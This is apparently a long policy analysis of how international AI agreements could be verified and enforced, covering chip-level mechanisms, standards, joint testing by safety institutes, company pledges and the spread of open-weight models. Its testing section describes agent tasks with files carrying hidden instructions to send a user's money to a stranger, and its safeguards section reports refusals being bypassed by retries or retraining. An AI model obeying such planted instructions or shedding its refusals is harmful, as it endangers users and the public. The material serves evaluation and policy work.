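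The enclosure is difficult to engineer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips produce much more heat than ordinary ones, and that the heat has to escape without leaving an opening for tampering. It adds that techniques against tampering exist but have not been tested extensively on the powerful chips used for AI training. According to Ansari, nobody had built the guarantee device or tested it against physical attack, and its proposers concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

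Ansari argues that the device does not have to be unbreakable. A national laboratory could probably defeat a single chip, but it could hardly defeat thousands one by one, and inspectors could look for signs of damage. The greater danger is a flaw that someone inserts during design or manufacture, since it would affect every chip in a production run. This level of security suits rules on large training runs, but it is less reassuring for a rule that a state could break with a handful of chips.

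### How soon could states use these tools?

The most optimistic detailed forecast is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules on computing in data centres was "No" now and "Yes" after five years. The rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rose only from "Very limited" to "Limited".

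The study based these ratings on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training over many small data centres, that AI could need much less compute than it does now, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that treaties might have to cover. One of its schemes would combine special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre, verified by all sides, where sensitive checks could run in private.

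The data-centre rating covers the use of AI as well as its development. This qualifies the contrast between compute and behaviour, because a chatbot running in a known building may be much easier to check than a model inside a drone. But the ratings are expert judgements about systems that nobody has built at this scale, and the five years begin only when governments start funding the work.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines his ratings with the status of the other proposals.

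| Tool | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections, cloud billing records and power meters | Where large clusters are and roughly how busy they are | Available, but they reveal little about the purpose of the work |
| Signed reports from individual AI chips | Which software a chip started with | In commercial use, but not secure against an owner who attacks the chip |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip's activity fits the declared work | Bench measurements |
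| Network taps | Whether declared work accounts for the data leaving a site | Design for a demonstration device |
| Re-running training segments | Whether a training transcript is genuine | Partial methods with no proof against forgery |
| On-chip compute meters and guarantee processors | How much computing a chip did, and under which rules | Proposed designs without working prototypes |

Signed reports are closer to practical use than the other new tools. NVIDIA's H100 chips have keys fixed at manufacture and can report which software they are running. But NVIDIA designed these features to protect customers who share a cloud, so the features do not defend the chip against physical attack by its owner. Ansari, citing a 2025 paper, writes that the protected mode does not work across many chips at once, which frontier training would require. NVIDIA had said it would add this in a later generation,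 so newer chips may already support it.

Ansari uses an earlier estimate that the most important mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. He thinks it could become much harder to require the mechanisms in every new chip by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites.

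Ansari acknowledges several weaknesses in his study. The ratings are his own reading of the published literature, no expert panel checked them, and secret work may be further ahead. He does not examine what the mechanisms would cost or who would support or oppose them. He also finds almost no research on monitoring the compute that finished models use, although models can become more capable by using more of it on each answer.

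Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate is shorter than Ansari's partly because their scheme could add equipment to data centres without waiting for new chips to replace old ones. Baker and colleagues also think external devices may be the best way to make existing chips verifiable. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but warn that until research has advanced substantially, a determined state could probably get around both the chip features and the external devices. A government that wants a verifiable agreement before the early 2030s would therefore have to rely mainly on external devices, inspections, whistleblowers and its own intelligence agencies.

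## Can shared standards and joint testing replace a treaty body?

Governments can start on standards and joint tests without waiting for new chips or sensors, and some already have. Under a treaty, one agency may write the rules, inspect sites and report violations. Without such an agency, standards organisations would have to write the rules, auditors or public testing institutes would have to check compliance, and buyers, insurers, courts and national regulators would have to penalise failure.

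### How a voluntary standard gains force

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published more than 24,500 standards. ISO cannot enforce them itself, but others can require compliance with them.

A large customer can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't comply with a shared standard. American federal agencies, for example, generally require cloud services to pass a common security assessment called FedRAMP. Insurers can charge more for an untested product or decline to cover it. Fire insurers in Chicago backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, and many American shops and building inspectors came to expect its mark on electrical goods. With AI, insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a premium. Since January 2026, American insurers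 have been able to use standard policy wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI.

Courts can treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Similarly, Texas's AI law offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through internal review while following a recognised risk framework. But Trager and colleagues warn that under existing American law, people harmed by AI may struggle even to establish that they can sue.

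National law and trade rules put stronger pressure on companies and governments to follow standards. In the EU, regulators presume that a product meets the law if it meets the officially recognised standard, so most makers follow the standard. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones that might favour local firms. This gives power to whoever writes the standards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese actors who pushed standards through a UN telecoms agency and then applied them to foreign companies in China, but it treats such misuse as exceptional.

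### Certifying procedures or behaviour

The main international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and covers management systems. To get a certificate, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds, and an outside auditor checks that it has done so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for managing risk, but a foreign government couldn't learn from it how often Claude would help someone attack a power grid.

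A performance standard would address that question directly by specifying a test, the conditions for running it and a pass mark, such as no successful attack in 3,000 independent attempts. A pass would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

Parts of such a standard exist in late 2026. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, has published a benchmark that grades chatbots by how often they give hazardous answers. AIUC-1, a private American standard for AI agents, combines an audit of procedures with regular adversarial tests and is linked to insurance. But no international standards body is known to have set a pass mark for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, such as helping to make biological weapons.

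Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, identify two ways certification can fail. A company may earn certification without changing what it does, or it may meet all of the programme's requirements without achieving the programme's goal. Management standards, like other promises about process, are especially prone to the second failure. Performance standards are prone to it in a different way, because developers may train their models to pass the test. Cihon and colleagues suggest keeping governance requirements stable and revising technical ones as AI changes. For frontier models, those revisions would have to come much faster than the several years an international standard usually takes.

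### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving national regulators to deal with companies. It would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. A small group could begin and admit others later.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. In one version, developers need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, and data centres need one if they hold more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Companies that train large models also need a licence, which depends on their security and past compliance.
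3. The organisation audits each state to see whether it has adopted the rules and can enforce them. A state without enough experts can ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.
6. After a grace period, a state can keep its certificate only if its own law contains these trade restrictions.

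The last requirement is meant to stop governments from leaving the cost of sanctions to others, which is a common problem. A government that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would put its own certificate at risk. Foreign inspectors would not normally enter an American or Chinese laboratory, so the design protects secrets better than international inspections would, but it also makes other states depend on what each national regulator reports about its own companies.

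The incentive to stay in the scheme is weakest for countries with large home markets. Suppose compliance costs a country's AI industry 5 per cent of its revenue. Leaving would be very expensive if members buy half of what the industry sells, but it would save money if they buy only 3 per cent. China and the United States have the largest home markets for AI, and their participation matters most. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

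States would also have to agree on which models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea define it by a property of the model and a numerical threshold. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content the model produces. A developer could therefore need a licence in South Korea for a model that falls outside the rules elsewhere.

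Border enforcement would also be difficult. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but a product may depend on an AI service that ran in another country and left no visible trace. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development.

### What aviation and banking show about listing

The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can stop their airlines from operating in the United States. The EU and China have related policies.

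Thailand's experience suggests that this pressure can change how a government regulates, at least in a country that depends heavily on tourism and foreign airports. In June 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Within months Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority, which made airlines apply for certification again. The FAA downgraded Thailand's rating in December 2015. ICAO removed its flag in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until April 2025.

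Audits can miss serious problems, as they did in Pakistan. In 2020 its aviation minister announced that about 260 of the country's 860 pilots held dubious licences. Years of international oversight had not prevented the problem, which Pakistani investigators uncovered after an accident. The EU then barred the national airline for more than four years.

In banking, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering. Officials from member states review each other's laws and assess 11 practical outcomes. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks elsewhere become warier of doing business there. In 2021 two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries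 were quicker to adopt FATF-compliant laws against terrorist financing.

It is much less clear whether these laws reduced crime. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but it found far less progress in putting them into practice. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. An AI version could have the same weakness, because governments might pass template laws but hire few people able to examine a frontier model.

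FATF, which the G7 countries started in 1989, is the only one of these precedents that worked without a treaty. ICAO rests on the Chicago Convention of 1944, and the International Maritime Organization, which Trager and colleagues also use as a model, rests on a convention too. FATF is good evidence that a body without a treaty can get laws changed, but weak evidence that such a body can reduce the underlying danger.

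### What the joint tests measured

A performance standard needs a test that different laboratories can run with the same result. Public institutes in several countries have been working on this through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a proof of concept. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) covers a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

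The third dealt with AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests by participants from eight countries and the European Commission. One covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Agents received tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and payment services. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

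Human graders judged that the larger of the two models tested passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures, so a regulator would want separate scores for danger and incompetence.

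The institutes also had two other AI models grade the same records. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task the user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. Disagreement on this scale could decide whether a product passes. If human graders pass an agent on 46 per cent of tasks, an AI grader that disagrees on 15 per cent of tasks, always in the agent's favour, would pass it on 61 per cent.

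The human graders also faced hard questions, such as whether an agent leaks data if it sends a patient's records to a doctor without removing the name. Institutes that answered differently would report different scores for identical behaviour. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to grade such cases before a test begins.

For the cybersecurity tests, the British, Australian and EU teams started from a common setup and varied the settings. They tested two open models on 40 professional-level hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one comparison, the stronger model succeeded in about 68 per cent of attempts on the easier set and about 11 per cent on the harder one. Changing the instructions had no significant effect, and raising the limit on how much text a model could process per task from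 2.5 million to 5 million tokens did little to improve results.

Results also depend on how institutes count success. On the easier set, each model solved about half of the exercises in some attempts but not others. If a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is about 89 per cent. An institute that reports the average would publish 20 per cent, while one that counts a single success as enough would probably record the task as solved. The 89 per cent figure is more relevant to a hacker who can keep trying.

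The exercise was not designed to measure how far institutes differ when they test the same thing. Singapore ran the main fraud and leak tests, and participants with the right language skills graded the results, so a gap between the French and Telugu results could come from the model, the translation or the graders. Each combination of language and model also had only one run. In the cyber tests, the institutes divided the work. In a direct comparison, several institutes would test the same model with the same written procedure, work separately until they finished, and then publish how much their results differed. Regulators would need that figure before they could treat another country's certificate as equal to their own.

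Seah and colleagues stress that they aimed to improve methods, not to rate the models. The network has made useful progress on methods without a treaty. But China is not a member, and the United States, which helped lead the first test, is not among the participants listed for the third. Most of the work on a common test has so far taken place without the two countries most worried about each other's models.

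### Where rivals could work together

Scientific contact between the United States and China is closer than relations between their governments suggest. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. Cold War rivals also cooperated on safety. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union because both sides would benefit if fewer weapons could be detonated without authorization.

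Bucknall and colleagues, who include Trager and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ask how such work could backfire. It might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. They apply these four risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Possible joint work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | A partner might hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance, or learn about the other's hardware |
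| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side may push wording that favours its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner could misuse the computers or tamper with them |
| Evaluation | Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | The tests may reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

Verification and protocols seem to be the less challenging areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. Developers could also publish the code so that others can search it for backdoors.

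Evaluation is harder because a good test is meant to draw out the most a model can do. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A method that reveals a dangerous ability may therefore also strengthen it.

This matters for the exchange of testing methods that Scott Bessent has said he expects between Washington and Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperation on evaluation, and they think tests for false or biased content carry little risk. The two governments could also share lessons like those from the joint tests, such as how many attempts to run and how to settle ambiguous cases, without exchanging questions about weapons.

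These are expert judgements about risk, and the paper does not measure the benefits. The safest topics may do the least to reassure a rival. A shared definition of an incident, for example, is easy to agree on because it reveals almost nothing. Joint work on verification would be worth more, but it would mainly be used to check compliance with an agreement, so it would help prepare for arms control as much as it would help replace it.

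### Company promises and their record

Most frontier developers have made safety promises of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, committed to publishing safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20.

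METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies by March 2025, which shows that a deadline and public attention can produce documents. Some came late. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, released a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August.

The documents are also thin. Researchers led by Lily Stelling scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, graded eight developers on their safety practices and gave none higher than a C+. Those grades reflect the institute's own view of what companies should do, and both assessments rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company may score worse than it deserves.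 They measure the quality of promises and practices better than they measure whether companies keep their word when doing so is against their interests.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge it had made in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy also put more emphasis on published risk reports and safety plans. A company in an assurance game has good reason to make its restraint depend on what others do, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a lead is significant. The change is also in tension with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for competition. Anthropic faced some criticism for the change but no penalty.

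Companies sometimes stop without a legal duty, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have decided otherwise.

The latest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The one-page text provides for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not specify what auditors must test.

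On 3 December the White House announced dates for the companies' commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January too. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to apply. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. Outsiders will be able to judge the Accord by early 2027 if the companies publish the standards and the auditors' findings, but the commitments announced so far do not clearly require them to publish either.

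### Duties in law

Laws can require much the same steps and attach penalties to them:

| | What the developer has to do | Who judges | Penalty written into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a framework and hold back models that exceed its thresholds | The developer | None |
| White House Accord (2026) | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | Auditors the developer hires, and its own board | None |
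| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

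The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €600 million. These powers are too new to have much of a record, but they apply even to companies that reject voluntary commitments. Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 and is still subject to the Act.

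California's law lets the state enforce a company's published framework, though the company still writes the framework. A developer could still drop a pledge, as Anthropic did, but it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days.

Illinois requires audits by law. The Accord's signatories have also promised audits, but no court would enforce that promise. Either way, an audit's value depends on what the auditor tests, so the lack of a performance standard is as much a problem for legislators as for companies.

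National laws also do not cover the systems that arms control is mainly about. The EU's Act excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Trager and colleagues likewise exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services, and propose separate arrangements for it. They expect slower progress there, and hope that civilian regulation will test methods that governments might later apply to their militaries.

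## What happens to a rule when the models are freely available?

A government can fine the company that built a model, but not everyone who has downloaded it. Most of the promises and laws adopted so far assume that the developer still controls the system and can correct or withdraw it, but capable AI also reaches people in ways that leave the developer with less control, or none.

### Four ways a capability spreads

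| Kind of availability | What people get | Who can still prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A copy they can run and alter | Suppliers of hardware, if the model needs a lot of it |
| Paid access | Answers from a model on someone else's computers | The company that runs the model, by monitoring, refusing or banning users |
| Falling training cost | The means to build a similar model | Chip makers and cloud companies, as long as training needs many chips |
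| Spreading expertise | The skill to train, adapt and use models | Almost nobody |

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The paper says that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards on copies in circulation, choose its users or withdraw the model. Deleting the files later achieves little because copies will still be online, as *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out.

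A developer that sells access to a model keeps control of it, but customers can use the answers they buy to train their own models more cheaply, a practice called distillation. Expertise also spreads when people change jobs. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026), mention that Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent, used to work for OpenAI.

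### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, includes an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so open models were not clearly catching up on this measure.

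AISI's figure covers only hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the 20-hour network it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

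The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were close to those of a closed model released four months earlier, but judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's larger number does not mean the gap has grown.

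The general estimate of a four-month gap may be too small. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. It also notes that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly and lower their scores, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

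AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Early evidence suggested that open models had not done so by the summer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning browser flaws into working attacks.

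None of these figures covers help with biological weapons. A gap in months also doesn't show whether open models are dangerous, because a model six months behind can still do roughly what the leading model could do six months ago. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

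### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, proposed requiring a licence to export the weights and other core technology of leading AI models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the rule would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on various measures. California's SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order.

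Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that developers become g times more efficient each year. After t years, the same capability takes

10^26 / g^t.

The compute needed to reach the capability falls to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 2.8 × 10^24 if it improves sixfold. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25. A developer with that much compute could reach the capability after about 18 months at the slower rate or 11 months at the faster one, using a fifth of the threshold compute.

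The number of chips needed falls in proportion. With the fast chips that Shavit assumed in his inspection scheme, a 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 13,000 of them. Two years later, the same capability would need about 1,400 or 360. CFG's *Double-edged tech* reports that several American universities have announced holdings of 100 to 300 NVIDIA H100s. H100s are slower than the chips Shavit assumed, but the gap is small enough that these holdings are still a concern.

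The rates are very uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. After two years, the capability would still need 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow end of that range, but only 3.6 × 10^24 at the fast end. They measured performance by how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall at a different rate. Some researchers also think many of the gains appear only in very large training runs, in which case small developers benefit less.

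Actual models give a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model scores 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, took a fifth as much compute and scores 146. Better methods may not explain the whole difference, because the newer model could also have had better data or been trained on other models' answers.

Compute used after the main training run can matter more than its size suggests. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on benchmarks for exploiting security flaws. An inspector who counted only the compute used to train the base model would see no difference between the two.

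China's top-ten test moves with the field, so it does not become outdated in this way. But a model may no longer need a licence on that ground once ten better models exist, even though it is as dangerous as before. The limit on parameters has a different weakness. ChinaTalk points out that companies can design models slightly below it.

### When one breach is enough

Cheaper training also increases the number of developers who have to keep a rule. If 100 of them each comply with probability 0.99, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all comply is

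0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent.

If five developers each had a 99 per cent chance of following a rule, and decided independently, the chance that all five would follow it would be about 95 per cent. With 100 developers, each would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of complying to reach the same figure. Real decisions are not independent, because a common law or a shared scare can lead all developers to comply, and a price war can tempt several to break the rule at once. But adding developers still makes it harder to rely on all of them.

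How much it matters that one company breaks a rule depends on the harm. A rule against discriminatory hiring software still prevents most of the damage if 99 of 100 companies follow it. But a rule against publishing models that could help someone start a pandemic has largely failed once a single company publishes one, even if the other 99 refuse.

A dangerous model can be released even when every developer means well. If any member of a group can act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the "unilateralist's curse". If 20 developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 64 per cent.

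Rules therefore differ greatly in how badly wide availability damages them:

| Rule | Who has to comply | Effect of freely available models |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear launch | Nine nuclear-armed states | Small, because few governments have the weapons |
| Developers do not publish dangerous leading models | A small group of companies, growing as training gets cheaper | The rule cannot reach models already published |
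| Armies limit autonomous weapons | Dozens of states, and armed groups | More groups can build such weapons without a leading developer's help |
| Nobody uses AI to attack hospitals or power grids | Everyone who runs a capable model | Attackers can remove safeguards |
| Nobody uses AI to make biological weapons | Nearly everyone with a capable model, and suppliers of materials | One failure could be catastrophic |

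The second row is the most promising for diplomacy. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* reports that Chinese laboratories provide nearly all current open language models. Before a model is released, only a few companies and perhaps two governments have to agree to a rule, but after release everyone who has a copy does. If each developer independently complies with probability 0.99, the chance that all comply is 94 per cent with six developers and 74 per cent with 30.

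A government's treaty promise not to transfer a model abroad means little if anyone can download the model. CFG notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, and the EU's rules on dual-use goods both leave out software that is generally available to the public. China's draft has a similar exemption, which in ChinaTalk's view gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. Negotiators could remove such exemptions for future models, but they cannot recall models that have already been released.

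### Safeguards after release

A developer's guarantee covers one set of weights and the filters and monitoring around it. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model, so the system in use is no longer the one the developer tested. AISI reports that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Undoing it may not even be necessary. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American testers develop attacks without objecting.

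Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. Some methods train a finished model to resist later changes, but several that looked strong in their inventors' tests failed when other researchers varied the attack. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats before training. The resulting model withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than models protected by earlier methods, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce its other abilities. But the model was small, and it could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt.

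Chinese companies apply a version of this idea to hacking. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing such material from training is cost-effective but "not perfect". It probably works less well for hacking than for biology, because finding and fixing security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities developed faster than it expected as training scaled up, so a company may not know in advance which material to leave out.

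As of 2026, these methods can make a dangerous ability harder to restore, but nobody has shown that they can stop a determined and well-funded group from restoring it. A developer can still offer a narrower guarantee, that a model lacks a dangerous ability even after experts have tried to add it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained versions of them to be as good as possible at biology and hacking and measured the results. Unlike a promise that the model will refuse, this guarantee also gives some information about what modified copies can do. It will become less reliable as attackers learn to retrain models better than the original testers could.

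### Who is answerable for a modified copy?

Someone other than the original developer, possibly anonymous, can modify a freely available model, and the user may live in a third country. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act partly address who is then responsible. In general, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Ansari puts ordinary fine-tuning at less than 1 per cent, so a person could remove a model's safeguards and stay far below that threshold.

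Contracts do little to fill the gap. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people alter and redistribute software and disclaims the maker's liability.

A more sensible rule would hold the developer responsible for dangers it could have foreseen at release, including the removal of safeguards known to be easy to remove. Anyone who modifies the model would be responsible for the dangers they add, and a website that hosts a harmful copy would have to act once it knows the copy is there. This would give companies a reason to test models with their safeguards removed. But it would also discourage small developers, who can't afford that much testing or a large damages claim, and it couldn't be enforced against someone who posts a model anonymously.

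### Delays, chips and access

In August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the delay to test and strengthen its controls and to work with vetted security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

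AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Two more weeks add about a tenth to a gap of four to seven months. That helps if software makers already know which flaws to fix, but many organisations take more than two weeks to install updates. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

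Withholding the weights is a stronger measure. Alibaba did this with its latest flagship Qwen model, which customers can use but not download. Companies may also have commercial reasons to withhold weights, and the state can reinforce that decision. Under China's draft, a company would need a licence to place a restricted model's weights on computers abroad, but not to serve foreign customers through an app or website, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A company serving customers through an app or website could still cut off anyone who misuses the model.

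The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* (2026) reports that the White House favors banning particular Chinese open models over banning all of them. Such a ban could keep a risky model out of American banks and hospitals, but it would do little to stop a hacker who already breaks the law. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing leading models has not covered open ones so far.

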